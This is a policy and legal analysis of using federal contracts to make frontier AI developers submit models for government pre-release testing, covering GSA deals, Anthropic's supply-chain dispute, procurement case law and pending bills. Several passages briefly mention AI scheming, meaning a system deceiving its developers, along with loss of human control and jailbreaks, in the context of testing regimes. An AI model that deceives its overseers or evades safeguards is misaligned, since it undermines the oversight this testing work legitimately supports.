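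The dispute over GSA's clause better indicates how industry would respond. The March draft banned AI components that foreign companies had made or controlled. The Coalition for Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, objected in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that this would make whole classes of components ineligible. GSA dropped the ban in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia then criticized the June draft, particularly its treatment of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause is narrower still.

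None of these objections was about testing, and the government kept its right to assess models. But one of them conflicts with a testing condition. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, told GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", Will reported. GSA moved in that direction when it tied the terms that subcontractors must accept to the handling of government data. A testing condition has to apply to the model's developer, because only the developer can hand over a model before release. Andrews's principle makes sense for protecting an agency's records, but the dangers that CAISI tests for, such as a model's ability to write attack code, do not depend on whose data the model handles.

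### ARI's turn to legislation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) itself dropped the idea within months. Its August 2026 blueprint for Congress, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, contains no provision on contract eligibility. Under the blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum safety standards, and government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices, perhaps with help from accredited private verifiers later. The statute would set the penalties.

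ARI did not explain the omission, but its May letter had presented the contract condition as a way to make oversight "immediately enforceable" while Congress prepared something more durable. In May, ARI worried that testing depended on developers' goodwill, but by August it was objecting that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A contract condition run by the same officials would not fix that problem unless it came with published criteria and a way to appeal.

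The blueprint addresses the problem by limiting the government's power. Officials could order an emergency halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI also changed its threshold, dropping the revenue test. The blueprint covers a developer that has both spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year and trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing power. In May, ARI had said that dollar thresholds captured frontier investment better than computing power alone. The blueprint still calls computing power an imperfect measure and would have the regulator revise the computing threshold regularly.

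The largest difference is that the blueprint covers models a developer uses only internally, since these can become dangerous before any customer sees them. In the Tamarack example, the sample clause does not cover what the company's own staff do with the new model before January 16. ARI had already acknowledged this weakness in May. Citing unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos, it called pre-release checks "necessary but insufficient" and asked for incident reporting as well.

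## Which developers and contracts a condition would reach

A developer will accept testing for the sake of federal sales only if those sales matter to it. In the Tamarack example, the penalty was a stop on new federal orders. The effect of that penalty depends on how much the orders are worth to the company, and some developers have no federal orders to lose.

### The OneGov deals

Civilian agencies can buy most of the leading American models through OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates one price for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule. The table lists eight of the AI and cloud deals GSA announced between August and November 2025, five of them at $1 or less per agency.

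| Company | Announced by | Offer in 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GSA, August 6 | ChatGPT Enterprise, $1 per agency for one year | Replaced on October 1 by a 50% discount on usage, for 27 months |
| Amazon Web Services | GSA, August 7 | Up to $1 billion in credits for cloud services and training | Runs to December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | GSA, August 12 | Claude, $1 per agency for up to one year | Extended to October 31, then replaced by a 40% discount on usage |
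| Google | GSA, August 21 | Gemini for Government, $0.47 per agency | Extended twice, now to February 28, 2027 |
| Microsoft | GSA, September 2 | Copilot free for up to 12 months for holders of its G5 government license | Announced sign-up period ended in September; some discounts last up to 36 months |
| Meta | GSA, September 22 | Llama models, which Meta gives away | No price or end date |
| xAI | GSA, September 25 | Grok, $0.42 per agency for 18 months | Runs to March 2027 |
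| Perplexity | GSA, November 19 | Enterprise Pro, $0.25 per agency for 18 months | Runs to about May 2027 |

These prices were far below what the products normally cost. ChatGPT Enterprise had been on the schedule at $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, but under the deal it paid $1.

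GSA described the first deals as a way for agencies to try the technology before committing to a long purchase. The replacement deals charge by the token, a small unit of text that developers use to measure usage. GSA said OpenAI's new deal has no minimum order and no spending commitment, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported the same of Anthropic's. Developers' federal revenue will therefore rise or fall with agencies' use, and a threat to cut it off will carry more weight in 2028 than in 2025 if agencies come to rely on the models.

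No one has published a total for what agencies spend on these models, though GSA does publish savings. In September it credited OneGov's AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, and by late October the savings had reached about $1.6 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026). The savings figures measure discounts, and agencies would surely have bought less at full price, so the figures overstate the business developers could lose.

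Google's offer (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, November 2026) ends in February 2027 and xAI's ends a month later, so GSA could write a testing duty into the replacements. OpenAI's deal runs to the end of 2028, so GSA would have to amend it midterm to add the duty before then.

A clause in GSA's own deals would still miss some federal purchases. Agencies can order ChatGPT and Claude through resellers and cloud marketplaces, so the sample clause binds any contractor that supplies a covered developer's model. Congress and the courts buy through their own contracts, and the Pentagon does the same for much of its work.

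### The Pentagon's awards

In July 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*.

A condition in the Multiple Award Schedule would not apply to these awards. A change to the FAR would reach them only if they were ordinary contracts rather than "other transactions". To cover military AI, the Defense Department would have to adopt the condition itself, or Congress would have to write one that applied to both kinds of agreement.

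Anthropic had lost its award by December 2026. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation led to the cancellation of its military contracts, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

### What exclusion cost Anthropic

Anthropic's case is the best available evidence of how a frontier developer is harmed when the government stops buying from it. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on their use for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account of the litigation, explains how the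 company won one case and lost the other.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation based on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law. She found that it violated the statute and punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

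The majority did not require proof of malice. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, but the judges thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. They also gave weight to the model's past refusals to do tasks, even though Anthropic had since fixed those problems. Every developer trains its own models and could update them, so the reasoning about training and updates could apply to any of Anthropic's competitors. In its October 13 request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors until it could cover any government contractor.

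On November 18 the administration urged the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms barred the military from using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management, and said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

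The exclusion has been narrower in practice than the February order suggested. CNBC reported that the military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after talks with the company collapsed. Outside the Pentagon, GSA signed its new discount agreement with Anthropic a month after the appeals court's ruling, and Wilkinson said the company's relations with civilian officials appeared solid.

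Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars, including missed business, and says its reputation has suffered too. No court has tested that estimate, and the company had an interest in a large number while it was asking judges for relief. Losses on that scale are harder to reconcile with the prospectus it gave investors before selling shares to the public, in which contracts with government agencies account for less than 1 percent of annual revenue, Reuters reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

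Both statements could be true if most of the damage came from private customers. The designation also stops defense contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, so a company that builds aircraft or writes military software has a reason to choose another model. The prospectus warned that the government's view of Anthropic could also affect its commercial customers and partners.

Investors did not treat the dispute as crippling. On November 19, with the designation in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest public offering on record, and its shares closed 17 percent above the offer price, Adevărul reported. The next morning they fell back toward the offer price. How much the company would have raised without the dispute is unknown.

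A testing condition like the sample clause would hurt a developer less than this, because it would leave an aircraft manufacturer, for example, free to use the developer's models in its own offices. Drafters could add leverage by barring contractors from using untested models in any federal work, but thousands of companies would then have to keep track of which models their software uses.

Anthropic gave up the military's business rather than loosen two restrictions on how its model could be used, which suggests that contracts may not change a company's position on a point of principle. But access for testers is a smaller request, and Anthropic had been granting it voluntarily since 2024.

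### How large the lever is

In early May 2026 Anthropic stated a run rate of roughly $47 billion, according to Particle News. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year. If the Pentagon had spent its entire $200 million ceiling in one year, the award would have made up about 0.4 percent of that total:

$200 million ÷ $47 billion ≈ 0.0043

The prospectus is newer, and "less than 1 percent" is consistent with the estimate. One percent of a $47 billion run rate is $470 million a year, so Anthropic's government contracts together were probably worth less than that.

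At its May rate, the company earned $200 million in about a day and a half. Its monthly revenue was about $3.9 billion. If a test delayed a new model by a month and cost the company 5 percent of that month's sales, the loss would roughly equal the whole Pentagon award. A developer comparing these amounts would accept a test that ran alongside its own launch preparations, but it might well refuse one that could postpone the launch, unless it expected other benefits from federal work.

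Companies that sell the government much more than AI have more business at stake. GSA estimated that its 2025 agreement with Microsoft, which covers office software, cloud computing and security tools, could save agencies $3.1 billion in its first year. Those discounts alone would be worth more than 15 times the Pentagon ceiling. xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which said in its share prospectus that strong relationships with government agencies are critical to its business, according to Reuters.

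ARI's letter left open whether the condition would cover only AI contracts or all federal contracts, and that choice therefore decides how strong the condition is. If it covered only AI contracts, the largest companies could lose them without much trouble. If it covered everything an affiliate sells, SpaceX could lose rocket launches because xAI had released a chatbot without government testing. Few developers would believe that threat, since the government would have to give up launches or its email system to punish a missed deadline. A middle course would suspend a company's AI sales to the government and leave its other contracts alone, but the penalty would then grow only as fast as federal use of AI.

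The government has stronger tools than its purchasing budget, such as export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. The restrictions, which the department later lifted, interrupted sales to every buyer, while the Pentagon's designation concerned one department and its suppliers.

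### What sellers gain besides revenue

A company that sells a $191 subscription for a fraction of a cent per user expects to gain something besides the fee. PYMNTS, a trade publication on payments and technology, suggested that the $1 deals could bring developers feedback from federal workers, and political goodwill while Washington debated how to regulate them. The deals also get employees used to one product, which gives its maker an advantage when the agency starts paying by use. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT when OpenAI signed its new agreement, according to *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026).

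Classified and other sensitive work is harder to win and harder to replace. Claude was running in classified US military systems before the dispute, and the military reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Al Jazeera's account in Adevărul. xAI's $0.42 offer came with a route to paid versions that meet FedRAMP and Defense Department security levels. A developer that has paid to go through those approvals recovers the money only if it stays eligible.

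Reputation could add the most to the condition's leverage, though nobody can estimate how much. A hospital or bank choosing a model might ask why the government had stopped buying one of its options. If private buyers started asking for a CAISI certificate, even a developer with no federal customers would have reason to get one. However, buyers might mistake the certificate for a safety approval, when the one in the sample clause confirms only that CAISI received the model.

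These benefits depend on agencies using the product, and PYMNTS noted that Anthropic's deal does not require any agency to use Claude. A developer with few federal users has little federal presence to protect.

### Who would be newly bound

All five developers with CAISI testing agreements sell to the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each made a OneGov deal, and all but Microsoft also won a Pentagon award in 2025. For these five, a condition would turn an existing practice into a duty with a penalty for breaking it. It would add less testing than its scope suggests, since CAISI already gets access to many of their models. It would matter mainly when a company wanted to skip a test or hand over a model two days before launch.

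Amazon, Meta and Perplexity have OneGov deals but were not among the five developers with agreements in May 2026.

A condition would affect **Amazon** most. It resells other companies' models through its cloud service, so it would have to obtain each covered developer's written agreement to testing. It also trains its own models, called Nova, and would have to submit its frontier models if its spending or revenue passed ARI's thresholds. Officials would need Amazon's internal figures to know whether it had passed them. Its cloud division also has large government sales at stake, with more than 11,000 government customers worldwide, according to GSA's announcement.

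A condition would be harder to apply to Meta, because anyone can download its Llama models and agencies can use them without buying anything from the company. MeriTalk pointed out that GSA therefore had no purchase to negotiate. The government would also have no payment to withhold if Meta refused testing. If a contractor built a system on Llama, the sample clause would require the contractor to get Meta's written agreement to testing. Meta would have little reason to sign for the sake of someone else's contract, so the contractor would probably switch models.

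GSA checked that Llama met federal requirements before offering it across the government, and it could also refuse to offer a new Meta model that CAISI had not tested. Agencies could then be told to use only models on GSA's list. That rule would cover any model agencies install, including free ones, so the testing condition would extend beyond procurement.

Perplexity sells a research tool that relies largely on other companies' models, so the rule would probably treat it as a supplier. If the tool used a covered developer's model, Perplexity would need that developer's agreement, and it would have no bargaining power over a company many times its size. The rule could therefore bar a small seller because of a large one's decision.

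The condition would not reach developers with no federal sales. These include companies that sell only to consumers and private businesses, start-ups that train a large model before they have a product, and foreign developers whose models Americans can download. Their models could be as dangerous as the ones CAISI tests. A current seller could also escape the condition by giving up its federal customers, which on Anthropic's figures would cost it less than 1 percent of its revenue, not counting any harm to its reputation.

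## Whether existing law allows a testing condition

If an excluded developer sued, the government could not cite any statute that mentions a testing condition. Several bills would authorize the condition, but until Congress passes one, officials would have to rely on general laws about standards and purchasing. Those laws give different powers to CAISI, the President and the agencies that buy AI.

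### What CAISI can do

Congress never created CAISI, so the center has only the powers of its parent, NIST. In January 2021, Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act, which added a section on AI (15 U.S.C. § 278h-1) to NIST's founding law of 1901.

The section requires NIST to advance "collaborative frameworks" and to support technical standards for trustworthy AI. NIST's director may also sponsor research on how well systems withstand attack, set up testbeds with private companies to look for vulnerabilities, and sign contracts and cooperative agreements. These powers appear to cover the voluntary testing CAISI does now.

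The section gives NIST no power to order a company to hand over a model, to inspect its offices or to fine it for refusing. Congress kept the rest of NIST's AI work voluntary too. It told NIST to write a risk management framework for AI but barred the agency from using the framework to require particular products. If CAISI announced that every frontier developer must submit its models, a developer could refuse, and a court would very probably side with the developer.

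A contract could require a developer to submit its model for testing, which CAISI cannot do itself. Under the sample clause, Tamarack would have to submit its model to CAISI because it had agreed in writing to testing so that a cloud company could sell the model to the Department of Labor. CAISI would need only the power to accept and test the model, which the 2021 law seems to provide.

A binding pass-fail test would go further than CAISI's statute supports, because a unit with no legal power over companies would be deciding which of them could sell to the government. A safer condition would have CAISI report its findings and leave the decision to the buying agency, which has authority to choose its suppliers. The agency would have to weigh the findings itself, because automatically adopting every CAISI verdict would invite the complaint that CAISI was still choosing the suppliers.

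### The President's power over purchasing

The President could order every agency to adopt the condition, but the order would need a basis in statute. Presidents usually rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (the Procurement Act), which also created GSA. The Act lets the President "prescribe policies and directives" that he considers necessary to carry it out, as long as they are consistent with it. Its stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of procurement, and most of the litigation has been about how much power those words give the President.

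The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). In November 1978, with inflation high, President Carter set limits on price and wage increases across the economy, capping annual pay increases at 7 percent, for example. The limits were voluntary, but a company that wanted a federal contract worth more than $5 million had to certify that it observed them. A contractor that broke them could lose the contract and its eligibility for others. Officials expected the requirement to cover about $50 billion of purchases, or 65 to 70 percent of procurement spending. Labor unions sued and won in the trial court.

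The full appeals court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that an order under the Act needs a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. He found one because the limits would hold down prices in agencies' negotiated contracts and, if they slowed inflation generally, would reduce the government's later costs. He cautioned that the ruling was not a "blank check". Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting, argued that Congress in 1949 had meant to improve the government's own operations, not to give the President a tool for managing the economy.

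Carter's program had the same structure as a testing condition. It made a voluntary standard compulsory for companies that wanted federal contracts. It also regulated those companies' behavior throughout their business, as the sample clause would.

In 1995, President Clinton used the Act to issue an order barring agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawful strikers. Congress had rejected a bill to stop such replacements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Court OKs Right to Fire Strikers*. The Justice Department maintained in an opinion on the order that every court to consider the Act had found the President's authority broad. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless struck the order down in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996) because federal labor law left employers free to hire permanent replacements. The government had conceded that a procurement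 order could not conflict with a prohibition in another statute, according to the court's later opinion denying a rehearing (available on FindLaw).

The D.C. Circuit required little justification when the President's order did not conflict with another statute. *UAW–Labor Employment and Training Corporation v. Chao* (2003) concerned an order by President George W. Bush that required contractors to post notices telling employees they could not be forced to join a union. Bush reasoned that better-informed workers are more productive. Judge Stephen Williams admitted that one could argue the opposite "with a straight face", but he upheld the order under what he called Kahn's "lenient standards". The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* noted that even an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency may be enough.

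### The vaccine mandate rulings

Two other appeals courts have since read the Act more narrowly. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require contractors to follow pandemic safety guidance, which included vaccinating their employees against Covid-19. Several states that hold federal contracts sued.

In the Eleventh Circuit's *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), Judge Britt Grant rejected the nexus test. She reasoned that the President may carry out only the Act's specific provisions, and that its statement of purpose is not one of them. On her reading, the President can tell agencies how to use the authority they already have but can't give them more. She found no provision that would let an agency impose a vaccine rule by itself. The Act, she wrote, lets agencies set "specific, output-related standards" so that their purchases have the features they want,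 and she considered a rule about the health of everyone who works for a contractor to be different in kind.

She also applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to speak clearly before the executive branch takes on a power of vast economic and political significance. She observed that when Congress wants to use procurement for a social purpose, it passes a law. For example, it barred agencies from contracting with companies convicted of certain air pollution crimes.

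Judge R. Lanier Anderson disagreed on the scope of the Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*, he thought the order fit "comfortably" within the President's power, and that the major questions doctrine had less force because Congress had delegated that power to an elected president rather than to an agency.

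Four months later the Fifth Circuit's *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) also ruled against the mandate but left the nexus test undecided. Judge Kurt Engelhardt worried that the test, combined with deference to the President, had almost no limit. He suggested it could let a president make contractors' employees lose weight on the theory that obesity causes absences. He relied on the major questions doctrine, noting that federal contractors employ about one-fifth of the US workforce. He added that the order governed employees' own medical decisions, unlike earlier presidents' orders, which had governed how employers behaved.

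Biden revoked the mandate in 2023 and the Supreme Court never ruled on it, so the disagreement among the appeals courts remains and would affect any order about AI testing. Federal law usually lets a challenger sue the government where the challenger is based. A developer in Texas could sue within the Fifth Circuit and a contractor in Georgia within the Eleventh, while the government would prefer to defend the order in Washington.

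### How the cases apply to AI testing

If the President ordered agencies to buy only model versions that CAISI had tested, the government could easily show the connection to economy and efficiency required under Kahn. An agency that learns of a flaw before installing a model avoids the cost of replacing it, and one CAISI test costs less than separate tests by 20 departments. The order would also have a fair chance in the Eleventh Circuit, because a test of the product itself is close to what Judge Grant meant by an output-related standard.

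The sample clause is harder to defend because it covers every new frontier model a developer releases, whether or not an agency plans to buy it. The government would have two arguments, one of which is about timing. In the Tamarack example, the cloud company wants to move the Department of Labor to the new model on March 1, the day it is released to the public. A test that began only when the department bought the model would come too late, so testing before release is the practical way to test what the department will use.

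The other argument is that federal networks face attacks from people using models the government never buys, so early warning of a model's hacking ability would help agencies prepare and save them money. The D.C. Circuit accepted similar reasoning in 1979, when President Carter argued that reducing inflation across the country would also lower the government's costs. The argument fails under Judge Grant's reading because the savings would not come from anything the agency was buying.

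Opponents would say that the condition's real purpose is public safety and that the government is using its purchasing power to regulate an industry. They could point out that the clause covers models made for banks or game companies. They would probably also raise the major questions doctrine, because a delayed release could affect a large part of the economy. Government lawyers could answer that the condition would bind a handful of companies, most of which already submit models voluntarily, and that it would regulate the companies' conduct rather than their employees' private choices. The objection would be weaker still under an access-only condition, because CAISI could not block a release.

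The Clinton case is less useful to opponents. No federal statute guarantees developers the right to release an untested model, so a testing condition has no obvious conflict with federal law like the one that defeated Clinton's order. Congress could create such a conflict by passing a law that reserved AI testing to another body or declared it voluntary.

A pass-fail condition covering all of a company's models would be the most open to legal challenge. Suppose Tamarack built a specialized biology model for drug companies, and CAISI judged it unsafe. That result would not be evidence about the quality of the model the Department of Labor uses to answer questions about benefits. To uphold the condition, a court would have to accept that the department needed to stop buying a sound product because CAISI had judged a different one unsafe.

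The President's order would also need a legal basis for covering defense contracts. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) explains that the law behind much defense purchasing lacks the Procurement Act's language about an economical and efficient system. Presidents have therefore cited the Procurement Act alone for orders covering both civilian and defense contracts. An order limited to GSA and the civilian departments would avoid the uncertainty about authority over defense purchasing, but it would leave out the Pentagon's AI contracts.

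### What an agency can require by itself

On Judge Grant's reading, an order is lawful only if the agencies could have imposed the condition themselves. Even in the D.C. Circuit, an order would be easier to defend if they could. An agency can specify what it wants to buy without the President's permission, but Congress limits how far it can restrict competition. It may describe its needs by function, performance or design. It may add restrictive terms "only to the extent necessary to satisfy the needs" of the agency, or where another law authorizes them. Extra requirements can exclude companies that could do the work, and a bidder may protest that a term is "unduly restrictive of competition".

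The outcome of such a protest would depend on what the agency buys and what CAISI tests. If the Department of Labor wants software that summarizes benefit claims, it can easily justify testing whether an attacker could trick the model into revealing claimants' records. But it would struggle to justify testing whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen. A national laboratory, whose scientists might use the model for sensitive biology, could justify the pathogen test more easily. GSA buys for agencies across the government and could cite their combined needs, but general public safety isn't a purchasing need of any one agency.

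If the agency makes the test a qualification requirement, meaning a requirement to prove quality before award, it must also follow 41 U.S.C. 3311 for civilian agencies or 10 U.S.C. 3243 for the military. Congress wrote these rules in 1984 to stop agencies from using tests and approved-product lists to protect established suppliers.

| What the agency must do | What that would involve for a frontier model |
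|---|---|
| Justify the requirement in writing, including why the bidder must meet it before award | Explaining why a test after award, such as GSA's clause allows, would come too late |
| Give potential bidders the standards on request, and make them no stricter than necessary | Disclosing the criteria, though not necessarily every test question |
| Estimate what testing will cost a bidder | Counting computing, staff time and the work of preparing a reduced-safeguard model |
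| Offer a prompt chance to qualify, at the bidder's expense, using its own facilities, another agency's or another approved method | Signing an agreement with CAISI, which would need enough staff to avoid a queue |
| If a contractor runs the tests, choose one that does not gain from having fewer qualified sellers | Excluding testers with a stake in a rival developer |
| Tell the bidder promptly whether it qualified and, if not, exactly why | Giving the developer specific findings, even if testers would rather hide their methods |

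These duties suit a published, pass-fail test run by CAISI fairly well, but they suit the secret cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 badly, since a bidder must be able to learn the standard. An agency can get a waiver when specifying standards would be unreasonable, but the waiver lasts at most two years and does not apply to lists of qualified products. The agency also can't reject a bidder merely for being absent from a list if the bidder can show that it or its product meets the standard, or will meet it by the award date. A small developer that missed CAISI's first round of tests could use this provision to demand a place in the competition.

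Focusing on the product makes the condition easier to apply to resellers. The bidder for the Department of Labor's contract is the cloud company, which did not train Tamarack's model and cannot change it. But either a product or a company can qualify, so the cloud company could rely on a certificate for the model version it offers.

An access-only condition may fall outside these rules, because the certificate in the sample clause confirms only that CAISI received the model and does not demonstrate the model's quality. If so, the agency would not have to write the justification or publish standards. It would still have to show that the condition was necessary to meet its needs, which would be harder without a quality standard. A department that never learned what CAISI found would struggle to explain why it needed to know that CAISI had received the model. Sharing CAISI's findings with the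 agency would answer that objection.

The qualification rules have traditionally been in FAR subpart 9.2. In 2025 the administration began overhauling the FAR to cut it back largely to what statutes require. It issued new model text part by part, and agencies adopted that text as departures from the old regulation before formal rulemaking. Anyone drafting a testing condition should therefore check which version of part 9 the agency follows. The duties in the table come from statutes, so overhauling the regulation cannot remove them.

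Agencies buy most AI subscriptions as commercial products, which raises a further problem. For those purchases, Congress told agencies to use, as far as practicable, only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that match standard commercial practice. Private buyers do not normally require suppliers to send unreleased products to a government laboratory. An agency acting alone would have trouble fitting a testing condition into either category. An executive order would put the condition in the first category, which gives agencies a practical reason to want one even if they have enough authority without it.

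Changing purchasing rules across an agency or the government also takes time. The law generally requires officials to publish a significant procurement rule for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect, except in urgent circumstances. In the Louisiana case, the trial judge found that the pandemic did not justify skipping the comment period for the vaccine rule, which suggests that the release of an impressive new model might not either.

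Agencies could also use the supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The law does not require proof of malice, so officials might argue that a developer's refusal to allow testing is itself a risk. But the law requires a finding about a particular source, so officials could not use it to impose a general testing rule. They would also have to explain why a missed test endangers the government's systems, and a refusal would be weak evidence of danger if the company had a good security record.

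### Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409

Opponents of a testing condition would probably quote section 3(c) of Trump's June 2026 order. It provides that nothing in "this section" authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. Several features of the wording published in the Federal Register make the provision a weak obstacle.

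The provision covers only section 3, which contains the cyber testing program, and Alston & Bird (2026) read it the same way. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes it as applying to the whole order. The provision keeps section 3 from being a source of licensing power but forbids nothing, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. A condition based on the Procurement Act or on an agency's own purchasing power would therefore not need section 3. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue for a violation of 3(c).

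The D.C. Circuit rejected almost the same argument in Kahn. The statute that created Carter's wage and price council provided that nothing in it authorized "any mandatory economic controls", and the unions argued that the contract condition was mandatory and therefore barred. The court answered that the provision did not matter because the condition rested on the Procurement Act instead. It also found that losing a contract was not the kind of legal compulsion that makes a rule mandatory, since nobody has a right to sell to the government.

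That second answer is more open to doubt today. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit itself treated a contract term that applied to all federal purchasing as regulation, at least for purposes of labor law. The Fifth Circuit rejected the idea that companies' ability to walk away from federal contracts is a check on the President, because the government is "no ordinary market participant". A developer could argue from these cases that a condition on every federal sale is mandatory in practice.

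Whether a testing condition amounts to "preclearance" depends on its design. Under the sample clause, CAISI must issue a certificate or a receipt, so a developer does not need approval to release a model. ARI's proposal would require approval "for release", which is preclearance in ordinary language, though only for companies that want federal customers. A condition that let an agency decline to buy a model that failed testing, without ruling on its release, would not be preclearance. Trump's own administration seems to accept the distinction, since GSA's clause gives the government the right to test the models it buys and to suspend their use.

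Section 3(b) would be a bigger problem for an agency that wanted to make the cyber program itself a condition of sale. Trump told the agencies to design a "voluntary framework", and a developer could reasonably object that a program it must join to keep its customers is not voluntary. The agency could use CAISI's tests instead, or the President could amend the order.

Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stay out of the program might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts even without a formal condition. Such an unwritten preference would be easier to challenge than a written one. Agencies must award contracts "based solely on the factors specified in the solicitation", so a developer that lost a contract because it had declined a test could protest unless the solicitation had listed testing as a factor.

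## Bills that would require testing by statute

Congress could require testing directly instead of through federal contracts. Three bills and one discussion draft from 2025 and 2026 would place duties on frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government. Two of the four would have the government test models, and the other two would rely mainly on private auditors.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

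Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would assign testing to the Energy Department, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and have long experience with classified work. The secretary of energy would have to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment.

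The bill covers any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold ARI later used in its blueprint, and sets no minimum for revenue or spending. A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for interstate or foreign commerce. A small company that reworked a very large open model for hospitals could therefore owe the same duties as the company that trained it. The duties begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, before there is a model to test. The secretary could propose a different threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it.

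Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department their code, training data, model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves) and details of a system's training and design. This is much more than the sample clause requires. Testers with the weights could remove a model's safeguards themselves instead of waiting for the developer to supply a reduced-safeguard version. But anyone who stole the weights could run the model, and the bill has no rule for protecting the weights. The bill provides for classified testing but has no confidentiality clause for company material and no exemption from public-records requests.

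The program would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of human control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its developers or operators. It also includes "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". CAISI can test for the dangers it covers by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds, but no comparable task would show how a model will affect employment. The department would have to invent a test for that or, more likely, write a forecast.

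The bill is more specific about testing for security risks. Testers would have to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) they expect attackers to use. Outside experts would make their own classified assessments where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks testers found.

Section 4 forbids anyone to release or sell a covered system, or publish it as open source, unless they are taking part in the program and have supplied what the department asked for. The ban does not depend on what the testers find, so the bill would apply an access-only condition to the whole market. If testers found in early February that Tamarack's new model could break into networks, the company could still give it to the banks on February 15.

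The bill does not set a minimum testing period or a deadline for the department. Tamarack could submit its model the day before release and argue that it had taken part. The department could also keep asking for more material, and Tamarack could not lawfully release the model until it had complied. The sample clause avoids both problems with its 30-day period and its receipt.

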